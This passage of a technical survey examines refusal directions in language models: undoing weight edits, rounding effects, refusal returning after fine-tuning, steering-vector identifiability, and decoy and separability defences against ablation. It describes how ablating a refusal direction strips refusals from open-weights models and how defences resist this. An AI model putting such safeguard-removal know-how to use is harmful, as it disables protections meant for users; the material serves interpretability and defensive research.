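To undo an intervention on activations, the experimenter only has to switch off the code that applies it. Comparing the model's weights with the originals can't confirm that the code is off, because the weights match either way.

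After a weight edit, the safest method is to reload a saved copy and compare it with the original number by number. Indirect evidence such as loss curves isn't enough, because two training runs can have curves that look the same even though their weights differ. For this reason, *ZOCheck* (2026), which presents a method for recovering interrupted training runs, computed a hash of all the parameters after every training step. A hash is a short fingerprint that will almost certainly differ if any of the numbers differ. The hashes of runs with one and three simulated failures matched those of an uninterrupted run throughout.

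Comparing a model's weights with a saved copy can falsely show that an edit has been undone. In common numerical software, the "copy" may occupy the same memory as the working weights, so an edit changes both and they still match. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) guards against this by checking that the working model shares no storage with the checkpoint it came from. Before measuring anything, the study also runs an unmodified model twice from the same random seed and requires the weights and outputs to match bit for bit.

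*Causal Structure is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled* (2026) audited edits to a library of mechanisms inside a network. Undoing the edits restored the stored state exactly in all 250 tests of a single edit and in all 1,000 tests with edits stacked 20 deep. An earlier check had found two defects in the auditing tools, so these also needed testing. The study's claim covers only the stored state, not behaviour.

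### Which edits a formula can reverse

Without a saved copy, an experimenter can sometimes calculate the original weights from the edited ones. Take a matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3), and the direction r = (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier examples. The product rᵀW is the row (1.2, 3.0), which determines how much the matrix writes along r for any input. Full removal, the weight-edit form of ablation, subtracts r times this row:

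W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

[[2, 1], [0, 3]] − [[0.72, 1.8], [0.96, 2.4]] = [[1.28, −0.8], [−0.96, 0.6]]

The edited matrix's output has no component along r. The row (1.2, 3.0) can't be recovered from the edited matrix alone, because full removal turns other matrices into the same one. For example, [[2.6, 1], [0.8, 3]] has the row (2.2, 3.0) along r, and it also becomes [[1.28, −0.8], [−0.96, 0.6]]. An experimenter who saved the row (1.2, 3.0) can restore the original matrix by adding r times that row to the edited one, and doesn't need a copy of the full original.

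Partial removal subtracts only a fraction a of the component, where a is between 0 and 1. Amplification adds a fraction instead. Both leave a known multiple of the original row, so both have an inverse:

| Edit | Edited matrix W′ | Row left along r | How to recover W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal | W − r(rᵀW) | None | Impossible without the saved row |
| Partial removal | W − a·r(rᵀW) | (1 − a) times the original | W′ + [a/(1 − a)]·r(rᵀW′) |
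| Amplification | W + a·r(rᵀW) | (1 + a) times the original | W′ − [a/(1 + a)]·r(rᵀW′) |

With a = 0.5, partial removal gives [[1.64, 0.1], [−0.48, 1.8]], whose component along r is the row (0.6, 1.5). Since a/(1 − a) = 1, adding r times (0.6, 1.5) restores the original matrix, [[2, 1], [0, 3]].

Computing the inverse requires both the direction r and the fraction a of the component that was removed. Applying the opposite edit at the same strength does not restore the original. For example, removing half of the component and then increasing the remainder by half leaves 75% of it. The inverse also amplifies errors more as a approaches 1. At a = 0.99, it multiplies any error in the remaining component by 100.

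*On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (Konduru, 2026) argues that after a change to a model's shared weights, no general procedure can reliably restore its behaviour without a saved copy or retraining. Partial removal and amplification are exceptions, since an experimenter who knows the settings can reverse them algebraically. The argument holds for full removal, and for ordinary training if nobody has recorded the total change to the weights. Konduru proposes freezing the original weights and putting every change into separate parameters that can be detached.

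### Rounding

These formulas assume exact arithmetic, but computers store weights with limited precision, often in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. According to *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026), the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near a weight w is about |w|/128.

If an experimenter stores the half-removed matrix in this format, its entries become approximately [[1.6406, 0.1001], [−0.4805, 1.7969]]. Applying the inverse formula and rounding again gives [[2, 1], [−0.00047, 3]], which matches the original exactly except for the entry that was zero.

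In *BrainSurgery*, Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in four Pythia models. They halved selected weights and then doubled them, which would change nothing in exact arithmetic, and compared the resulting models with the originals on 70 prompts. The table gives the results for FP16, another 16-bit format.

| Model | Weight arrays restored exactly | Identical replies of 32 tokens | Same multiple-choice answers |
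|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 68 of 94 | 34 of 70 | 60 of 60 |
| Pythia 410M | 266 of 364 | 59 of 70 | 58 of 60 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 354 of 484 | 64 of 70 | 58 of 60 |
| Pythia 12B | 398 of 544 | 49 of 70 | 57 of 60 |

With 32-bit numbers, all the arrays and measured outputs returned exactly to their original values. Halving a floating-point number normally changes only its exponent, so the loss in FP16 probably comes from the smallest weights, where the exponent can't go any lower and halving drops a digit.

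Whether a change is detected also depends on the test. Fewer than half of the smallest model's replies were identical to the originals, but all 60 of its multiple-choice answers matched. A refusal rate could also miss such a change, because it only records whether each reply is a refusal.

Rounding can also cancel part of an edit before anyone tries to undo it. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), a study of models that control robots, calculates that an update of 0.00001 can't change any bfloat16 weight larger than about 0.004. In one part of a model it examined, 88% of the weights were larger than that. If a very weak edit has no effect on refusal, the experimenter should check that the stored weights changed.

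### Comparing the outputs

Output tests compare the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next token. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y))

The sum runs over the possible tokens y, with p(y) the probability in the original model and q(y) the probability in the other. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Konduru averages it over a fixed set of inputs and defines a recoverability factor:

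RF = 1 − D(original‖recovered) / D(original‖changed)

An RF of 1 means that the outputs match the original exactly, and 0 means that the attempted repair brought them no closer to it. Suppose that a model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 originally, 0.1 after an edit, and 0.8 after an attempt to undo the edit. If we count only refusing and not refusing as outcomes, the divergence falls from 1.76 to 0.037, giving an RF of 0.98. The model is still twice as likely not to refuse as it was originally, despite the nearly perfect RF. Reports should therefore give the raw divergence and the refusal probabilities alongside the RF. The RF becomes negative if the attempted repair moves the outputs further from the original, although Konduru describes it as lying between 0 and 1.

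Even an unchanged model can give different outputs in two runs. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models that always chose the most probable token, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size (the number of requests processed together). Results were nearly identical with 32-bit numbers, but varied moderately with FP16 and substantially with bfloat16. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which attributes the variation in hosted models to batch size changing with server demand.

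*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation between identical runs is significant for token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. Prompts that a model refuses almost every time should therefore give stable results, while results on borderline prompts may differ even if the model has not changed. Experimenters can measure this variation first by running the unmodified model more than once on the same hardware and comparing the results. If the restored model differs from the original by more than the unmodified runs differ from each other, some effect of the intervention probably remains.

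Stored activations are one way an intervention can still have an effect after it has been removed. While writing a reply, a model usually keeps a cache of vectors, called keys and values, for each earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes these vectors once, after the model has read the prompt, and the change keeps affecting the tokens that follow. A cache filled during an intervention can likewise carry the intervention's effect into a later test, so the test has to start with an empty cache.

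Text generated during an intervention can also prolong its effect. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, reasoning written during an intervention changed the unmodified model's answers. The restored model should therefore receive only the original prompt, with no text from the intervention.

A model can produce its original outputs again without having its original weights back. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) studied edits that change a fact a model has learned, and restored the original outputs with high accuracy using an approximation of the edited weights, without access to the originals. Different outputs are also poor evidence of a large internal change. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) studied methods for making models forget material and found that small changes near the output could distort test scores while the internal features stayed intact.

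### Repeating the original intervention

Researchers can test whether the original refusal mechanism has returned by repeating the intervention that revealed it. If ablating a direction originally stopped most refusals, it should do so again in the restored model. If those refusals now continue despite the ablation, the model must be producing at least some of them differently. This test is essential when refusal has returned through further training, because the weights then differ from the original, but it is only an extra check when every weight matches the saved copy.

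The refusal direction may have moved during that training. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) tracked the refusal directions of three models during ordinary instruction tuning. In all three, the direction drifted from the original, most quickly early in training, and the drift was consistently strong in the deeper layers. If ablating the old direction fails, the model may therefore be using much the same mechanism with a different direction. Estimating the direction again from the current model and repeating the ablation helps to distinguish this from a change in the mechanism.

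### Refusal can return while the edit stays in place

Glass and colleagues studied what happens to a weight edit when someone trains the edited model further for ordinary purposes. On each of five chat models, they tested an edit that reduced refusal and another that amplified a direction for short answers. They then trained separate copies of each edited model by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

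They measured refusal on 100 harmful requests and defined a preservation score:

P = (R_original − R_trained) / (R_original − R_edited)

Each R is a refusal rate. A score of 1 means the edit's effect on behaviour fully survived training, and 0 means refusal returned to its original rate. For Llama 3.2 3B after supervised fine-tuning, P = (0.97 − 0.63) / (0.97 − 0.08) = 0.38, so the edit kept 38% of its effect.

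| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then fine-tuned | Original, then fine-tuned | Edited, then RLHF | P after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
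| Mean | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

On average, the edit lowered refusal from 0.90 to 0.06, and supervised fine-tuning brought it back to 0.61. After RLHF, it was still only 0.07. Fine-tuning restored much of the refusal even though the researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of the training examples, or roughly 260, were refusals.

SOLAR's edit was probably still suppressing some refusals after fine-tuning, although its score suggests that the edit had lost all its effect. The difference depends on the baseline. Refusal in the edited version reached 0.62, close to the unedited model's 0.60 before fine-tuning, but the same fine-tuning raised the unedited model to 0.79. Across all five models, the edited versions refused 33 percentage points less often than unedited versions with the same fine-tuning.

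The removal was partial in the two models with the lowest scores, Qwen and SOLAR, and full in the Llama models. Partial removal leaves some of the original signal for training to build on, which might explain the stronger recovery. But the edit type and the model family changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The edit for short answers gave less consistent results. It reduced the average answer length from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens, and the average was 59.4 after RLHF. Fine-tuning preserved the effect in all three Llama models, but reversed much of it in Qwen and all of it in SOLAR. Glass and colleagues note that the fine-tuning data contained refusals but little that specifically encouraged long answers. This fits their view that an edit loses more of its effect when training works against it, though they didn't test this by varying the share of refusals.

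### How much of the edit was reversed

Training could have restored refusal by putting back what the edit removed. Glass and colleagues tested this with a recovery ratio based on the length of the row that a matrix has along the edited direction r:

ρ = (‖rᵀW_trained‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖) / (‖rᵀW_original‖ − ‖rᵀW_edited‖)

If ρ is 0, training has not changed the length of the row. If it is 1, the row has its original length again.

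Length alone can be misleading, as the 2×2 example shows. Full removal changes the row from (1.2, 3.0) to (0, 0). If training then changes the row to (0.12, 0.3), it restores a tenth of the original, and ρ is 0.1. If training changes it to (0.3, −0.12) instead, ρ is still 0.1, but the new row is perpendicular to the original, so training has reversed none of the edit.

The researchers therefore also calculated a reversal fraction:

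reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

Here E is the change from the edit, U is the change from training, and ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. In the example, the reversal fraction is 0.1 for the row (0.12, 0.3) and 0 for the row (0.3, −0.12).

In all 20 combinations of model, edit and training method, ρ stayed below 0.02. Training reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, and 0.09% on average. Refusal therefore returned without training reversing the edit. SOLAR after supervised fine-tuning had both the largest reversal and the greatest recovery of refusal. The correlation between recovery in behaviour and recovery in the weights was 0.23 and not statistically significant. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, so the small size of the reversals is better evidence than the lack of a significant correlation.

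On average, training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions, but very few of these changes pointed back towards the original weights. In the six runs where the refusal direction had been fully removed, the new row and the original row had an average cosine similarity of only 0.071.

In a possibly related finding, *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that factual edits caused limited, localised changes in activations, whereas later fine-tuning shifted activations across a broader range of layers. The study suggests that this wider drift can overwhelm an edit. It measured activations rather than the edited weights, so its account is compatible with an edit surviving in the weights but losing its effect.

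The earlier formula for refusal, g·h > t, suggests how this could happen. An edit that weakens the signal h makes the model refuse less. Training can restore refusal without restoring h, either by strengthening the response g to the remaining signal or by lowering the threshold t. Glass and colleagues tracked only part of each network, so the signal might also come from weights they didn't measure.

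### Why fine-tuning and RLHF can't be compared here

The RLHF and supervised fine-tuning runs differed in much more than the training method, so Glass and colleagues avoid a formal comparison. The refusal rates therefore aren't enough to conclude that RLHF preserves weight edits and supervised fine-tuning doesn't.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Data | General instructions with sample replies | Prompts from a separate set of conversations |
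| Pressure towards refusal | Examples of refusals to copy | Low scores for harmful replies |
| Training steps | 1,024 | About 420 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |

If an edited model refuses only 6% of harmful requests, RLHF has few refusals to reward, so it pushes the model towards refusing much less strongly than training it to copy written refusals does.

The RLHF run also moved the weights less. In the refusal experiments, its change along the edited direction averaged 0.7% of the original row's length, compared with 2.1% for supervised fine-tuning. Rounding could have contributed. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* found that, at the same learning rate, only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bfloat16 weights in a small Qwen model changed at each step. Glass and colleagues list bfloat16 as their training precision. If their RLHF run had no 32-bit copy of the weights in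 which small updates could build up, rounding would have discarded many of those updates. A fair comparison of the two methods would use the same requests and move the weights equally far.

### Whether the recovered refusal uses the old direction

Glass and colleagues did not ablate the original direction again after training, so they can't say whether the recovered refusal still depends on it. They suspect it doesn't, because refusal returned while the edit remained in the weights. Repeating the ablation with the old direction and with a newly estimated one would help distinguish the possible explanations.

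| Old direction ablated again | New direction ablated | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals stop | Not needed | Later layers respond more strongly to the remaining signal, or other weights now supply it |
| Refusals continue | Refusals stop | Refusal now depends on a different direction |
| Refusals continue | Refusals continue | Several routes lead to refusal, or no single direction captures the route |

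The last two outcomes would not show that training had built something new, because the model might have started using a backup route that existed before the edit. To check this, researchers would have to look for the same route in the original model.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* shows that a model can learn to refuse without its earlier refusal directions. Its method repeatedly finds a refusal direction, removes it and all earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse again. After ten rounds on Llama 3 8B, ablating all ten directions together raised the rate of harmful replies from 0% to 1%. In a comparison version, each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could keep using the earlier ones during training. Ablating the ten directions from that version raised the rate to 97%.

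Full removal also eliminated the original direction from Glass and colleagues' Llama models before training began, so refusal could plausibly have moved to other directions. But the fail-closed method trained on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and held the old directions at zero throughout. The ordinary fine-tuning data contained only a few hundred refusals, and nothing prevented the model from using the old direction again.

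## What a successful intervention proves about the mechanism

Suppose that adding a direction r makes a model refuse, and ablating r stops its refusals. Researchers often move from this result to a claim about what r means, by way of four statements:

1. Changing r changes how often the model refuses.
2. Therefore r controls refusal.
3. Therefore the model uses r when it refuses.
4. Therefore r represents refusal.

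The experiment measured only the first of these. Each "therefore" needs further evidence, and a different kind of evidence every time.

### From control to representation

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use refusal as an example to explain which claims different kinds of evidence can support. They sort questions about a network by the three rungs of computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder.

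| Rung | Question about refusal | What a positive answer supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | Refusal can be predicted from this layer | Whether the model uses those activations |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change refusal? | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new kinds of prompt |
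| Counterfactual | Which change would have made the model refuse a prompt that it answered? | This change would have produced a refusal of this prompt | What would happen with other prompts |

Ablation and addition show that changing r changes refusal for the prompts, strengths and scoring method used in the experiment. To say that r controls refusal, a researcher also has to show that the effect carries over to other prompts and that an equally large change in another direction wouldn't have the same effect. Arditi and colleagues tested their directions on new requests in thirteen models, and Leung added a random direction for comparison in one small model. The claim that r controls refusal therefore has fairly good support for plain harmful requests.

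The third statement is about what happens without intervention. Ablation is better evidence for it than addition, because ablation removes a signal that the network's own layers produced.

Joshi and colleagues argue that even this isn't enough to call a component necessary. Calling it necessary means claiming that the model would not have refused this prompt without it, and they think such a counterfactual claim requires a causal model that specifies what stays fixed when the component is removed. This objection seems too strong for a single prompt. If the model always picks the most probable token, an experimenter can run the prompt with and without r and compare the replies.

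The comparison can't settle which other parts of the network should be free to respond. If a backup head starts pushing the model towards refusal once r is gone, the model still refuses and r looks unnecessary. If the experimenter holds that head at its original output, the model may stop refusing. Both results are correct, so anyone claiming that r is necessary has to state whether other parts of the network were free to respond.

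The fourth statement gives r a meaning, and that meaning depends on which prompts the researcher compared. The usual prompts don't separate refusal from harm. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The reply inversion task separated refusal from harm because the two labels predicted opposite answers.

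Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for each, and found that 47% to 54% could be read as claiming more than the method supports. The lower figure excludes claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase such as "the circuit". A language model did the main annotation, and several language models agreed only moderately on how strong each claim was. Claims using "encodes" or "represents" were also counted as counterfactual, though many researchers use these words loosely. Joshi and colleagues warn that the figures describe wording and are not evidence that the findings are wrong.

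Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, defended by Nanda and others, that judges interpretability by success on well-chosen test tasks. For someone who only wants a model to refuse more often, the first two statements may well be enough, as long as the intervention works. But we can't predict from them when it will stop working, because that depends on what the later layers respond to.

### Different vectors with the same effect

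There is also a problem with the second statement if it means that r, and no other vector, controls refusal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that tests on a model's outputs can't single out one steering vector, meaning a vector used for activation addition. They start from how a small change to the activation h at one layer affects the output scores:

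output(h + a·v) ≈ output(h) + a·Jv

The Jacobian matrix J gives the change in each output score per unit change in each entry of h. If a vector n has no first-order effect on the output, then Jn = 0, so J(v + n) = Jv. To first order, adding v + n therefore has the same effect as adding v.

Suppose activations have three dimensions and there are two output scores, one for a word that begins a refusal and one for a word that begins an answer. Let the rows of J be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Adding the vector n = (1, −1, 1) changes neither score, so we can add any multiple of it to v = (2, 1, 0) without changing v's effect on the scores.

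| Vector added | How it is made | Change in the two scores | Angle with v |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | v | 3 and 1 | 0° |
| (3, 0, 1) | v + n | 3 and 1 | 32° |
| (−3, 6, −5) | v − 5n | 3 and 1 | 90° |

The last vector is perpendicular to v but has exactly the same effect. An experimenter who only added vectors and read the scores couldn't tell which of the three vectors the model's own layers produce.

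But ablation can separate some of these vectors. If the activation is (4, 2, 0), ablating v removes the whole activation and lowers the scores by 6 and 2. Ablating (−3, 6, −5) removes nothing, because the activation has no component along that vector. The argument is therefore strongest against claims that rest on addition alone, and weaker against a direction that has passed both the addition and ablation tests, as Arditi and colleagues' did.

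The equation treats everything after the chosen layer as linear, which is reasonable for small changes but less so for the large ones common in steering. It also covers an intervention at only one layer. Because J differs from prompt to prompt, n must have no effect on any of the prompts, which is a stronger condition than having no effect on one.

Venkatesh and Kurapath believe that such vectors are plentiful, because the activations from 200 prompts varied appreciably along only 57 to 139 dimensions, out of 4,096 in one model and 2,048 in the other. This is weak evidence, because activations from 200 prompts can't vary along more than 199 dimensions in any model, and a direction along which activations vary little may still affect the output strongly when an intervention shifts them along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the directions with little variation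 are the ones that leave the output unchanged.

### How large the perturbations were

The main experiment tested formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, but not refusal, in chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each trait, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a difference-in-means vector v from 50 pairs of prompts. They then generated replies to 100 new prompts, first with v added and then with v plus a random perpendicular vector of length one. They used classifiers to score the trait in the replies.

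With ten random vectors per trait, the scores in the two conditions differed on average by about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. By convention, a difference below 0.2 is negligible.

The strength of this evidence depends on the length of v, which Venkatesh and Kurapath don't state. If v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by less than 6 degrees. Two nearly identical vectors should have nearly identical effects even if the network doesn't ignore any direction.

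A second, fairer test used perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. These vectors changed the scores 54% to 105% as much as v did. This result goes against the argument, because the change should have been small if most of the perpendicular vector had no effect on the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath take this test as support because the change was 27% to 53% smaller than the difference between steering with v and with a random vector of the same length. But swapping v for a random vector removes v's effect and adds another, so that difference should be larger either way. The sizes of two unrelated changes combine like the short sides of a right triangle. For formality in Qwen, v changed the scores by 43.7 and the perpendicular vector by 40.9, for a combined distance of about 60. The measured distance for the random vector was 57.8,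 about what we'd expect if the perpendicular vector were as disruptive as any other.

The size of the original effect matters too. If v barely changes a trait, then v alone and v plus something else will score alike because neither has much effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that steering worked and plot the scores against steering strength, but they don't report how much v alone changed the scores.

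Another of their results is a reason for doubt. They compared v with a vector from a different method, principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed partly in opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), yet the replies differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Two such vectors could have the same effect, but the replies would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on sentiment.

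Another test used prompts like those v came from, along with prompts on other topics and in other genres. On the first kind, the difference between v and the perturbed vector reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise normally makes such a difference look smaller, because the calculation divides by the spread of the scores.

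The conclusion may still be right for refusal, but the evidence comes from other experiments. Cheng and colleagues found refusal vectors with low cosine similarities that worked through nearly the same circuit, and each direction in a refusal cone has an effect by itself. For other behaviours, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well. Finding one working direction therefore shows one way to control refusal, and there are probably others.

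### Steering without the model's usual state

If several vectors have the same effect, we can ask whether a successful one puts the network into the state it reaches without intervention. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, first built a case in which an edit clearly does this. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write the current state after each one. They then edited the activation at one written state, without changing the text, and observed what the model wrote next.

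The model applied the next move to the edited state 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another. With the same kind of edit in a random direction, it did so about 2% of the time. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the move, the next state changed to match. The edit had evidently replaced a value that later computation used, rather than just pushing the model towards a certain answer.

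The researchers then looked at ordinary steering in two settings without such a known rule. A Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model translated English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, all with the right answers in the correct version and with the same answers assigned to the wrong examples in the shuffled version. The researchers built the steering vector from the average output of a few attention heads on correct prompts, then added it at one layer while the model read a shuffled prompt.

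They compared this with transplanting the natural activation, which is the one the model produced on the correct version of the same prompt. Transplanting it at the chosen layer and all later layers made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the gain from that transplant, where the gain is how much the log-probability of the right answer rose relative to that of a wrong one.

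| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural activation at all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Natural activation at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at full strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Steering vector, shortened to the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Vector for another task, same length as the steering vector | 66.5% | −2.8% |
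| Random direction, same length as the steering vector | 17.5% | −31.6% |

The steering vector worked well at a layer where the model's own activation had almost no effect, so it can't have worked by restoring that activation. At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between activations on the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer.

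The model does normally compute something like this vector, but in later layers. Shih and colleagues took it from heads in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama, but added it at layers 7 and 8, so there is no reason to expect the natural activation at the earlier layer to contain it. The transplant also replaced the activation at the last token only, so later layers could still read the shuffled examples at the earlier positions. The researchers chose one setting per model in which steering worked well, and say that they can't rule out a task state elsewhere in the network.

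Neither task involved refusal, and refusal directions can work at a size where these steering vectors failed. Arditi and colleagues made models refuse harmless requests by adding the difference in means at a single layer, without rescaling it. This result is less reassuring for experiments that choose a strength because it produces many refusals, as Joad and colleagues did.

Even a push of natural length gives a harmless request the average component along r of harmful requests while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. This combination may rarely occur in ordinary use.

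### When a failed intervention misleads

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a direction can fail to change a behaviour that the network does represent. Braun tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Adding a vector worked reliably for some behaviours and poorly for others. It worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when examples with and without the behaviour were further apart along the vector.

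Braun suggests that steering fails where a straight line is a poor approximation to how the network represents the behaviour. The evidence is a correlation across behaviours, so something else could cause the failures, but a small example shows how Braun's explanation could work. Suppose that one kind of harmful request gives the activation (0, 3), another gives (0, −3), and harmless requests give (0, 0). Later layers trigger a refusal whenever the second number is far from zero. The network separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, but both groups average (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction.

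The same caution applies to ablation, which can fail because the direction was poorly estimated or the operation was unsuitable, even if the direction exists. A negative result is more informative if the researcher shows that the same procedure works on a model or behaviour where the answer is known.

### Models built to defeat the standard estimate

Two defences from 2026 create this situation on purpose, so that open-weights models keep refusing after someone ablates the difference in means. Their results are also relevant to how researchers interpret that estimate.

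*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) edits a small number of neurons so that harmful requests trigger a large extra signal, the decoy, in a direction perpendicular to refusal. The decoy makes up most of the difference between harmful and harmless activations, so the standard estimate of the refusal direction points towards the decoy.

Suppose the difference in means was 5r before the edit and the decoy adds 50u, with u perpendicular to r. The new estimate points along 5r + 50u and has a cosine of about 0.1 with r. By the earlier formula for two overlapping directions, ablating this new direction removes only about 1% of a signal that later layers write purely along r.

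The researchers ablated the standard estimate in six models with and without the defence. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that then received a harmful reply, averaged over four versions of the test and three judges.

| Model | Without the defence | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 85.1 | 1.8 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 84.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 | 8.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.5 | 0.0 |
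| Mistral 7B | 86.3 | 0.0 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0 | 2.0 |

The defended Llama-3 still answered 91.6% of harmless requests that look dangerous, compared with 94.8% before the edit, so the result didn't come from refusing everything. Its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 68.1% to 66.8%. In the middle layers that Muhamed and colleagues checked in three of the models, the new estimate of the refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the one they had found before the edit.

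The decoy signal distinguishes harmful from harmless requests but does not make the model refuse. The edit leaves the old refusal direction in place and changes what the average picks up, so someone who didn't know about the edit might wrongly conclude from the failed ablation that refusal in this model has no direction.

The second defence makes the difference between the two groups smaller. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, fine-tune a small set of added weights to reduce the separability of harmful and harmless activations along the difference in means:

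separability = (difference between the group averages)² / (sum of the group variances)

In the two-dimensional example from the start, the groups' components along r average 6.2 and 1.2, with variances of 0.64 and 0.04. Their separability is 25/0.68, or about 37. If the averages were 1 apart and both variances were 4, the separability would be 0.125, and the groups would mostly overlap along r.

Training on this measure alone could erase the model's ability to refuse along with the signal. Brugere and colleagues therefore add loss terms that preserve the original model's refusals of harmful requests and its answers to benign ones. Refusal then has to depend on something that ablating the estimated direction doesn't remove.

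The method reportedly kept the models useful and had the best mean composite score in a comparison with six published defences under five attacks, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The ranking doesn't show how often each model kept refusing, but it suggests that a model can refuse well even when the usual average carries little information about the difference between harmful and harmless requests.

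Both defences required a deliberate change to the network, so they aren't evidence that ordinary chat models contain decoys. Something similar could happen by accident, though, if a researcher's harmful and harmless prompts differ so much in topic or style that this difference dominates the estimate.

### Controls that strengthen a claim

A study should at least compare its direction with a random one of the same length, as Joad and colleagues did with random features. This test can still be too easy to pass. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment, the steering vector had 54.4% of the reference effect and a random direction had 17.5%, but the vector for a different task had 66.5%, so beating the random direction didn't show that the steering vector was specific to its task. Random directions mostly point where activations hardly vary, so a better comparison uses directions that the network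 plausibly produces for other purposes. For refusal, these might be directions for sentiment or formality.

Testing on new prompts shows whether a direction works beyond the examples used to find it. New prompts are most useful if they come from a different source, because new samples from the same collection usually share its topics and phrasing. Choosing settings such as layer and strength also requires separate prompts. Shih and colleagues used 45 prompts to build each vector, others to choose the layer and strength, and 64 more for the final comparison. They decided on the analysis before looking at the results of that comparison.

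When an estimate could vary, repeating it helps show how much of a result is due to chance. Brugere and colleagues trained each defence with three random seeds and combined these with three attack seeds. From a single run, they could have mistaken a lucky estimate for a robust model.

Using several judges reduces the risk that a result depends on how one classifier defines a refusal. Muhamed and colleagues averaged three judges, but an average hides disagreement, and judges trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Reporting each judge separately and having people read the disputed replies would reveal more. Brugere and colleagues also measured whether replies were coherent and direct, so that a damaged model wouldn't be mistaken for one that refuses.

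To settle what a direction represents, researchers also need a task in which rival explanations predict opposite answers, as reply inversion did for harm and refusal. Shih and colleagues tested a steering vector this way by assigning the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapping the labels. If the vector represented "give the correct answer", its effect should have moved to the other label. Without steering, the models followed the swapped assignment on most prompts (93.3% in Qwen and 70.3% in Llama), which shows that they could use it. The vector's effect did not follow the swap in either model, and part of it stayed with the same printed label regardless of what that label stood for.
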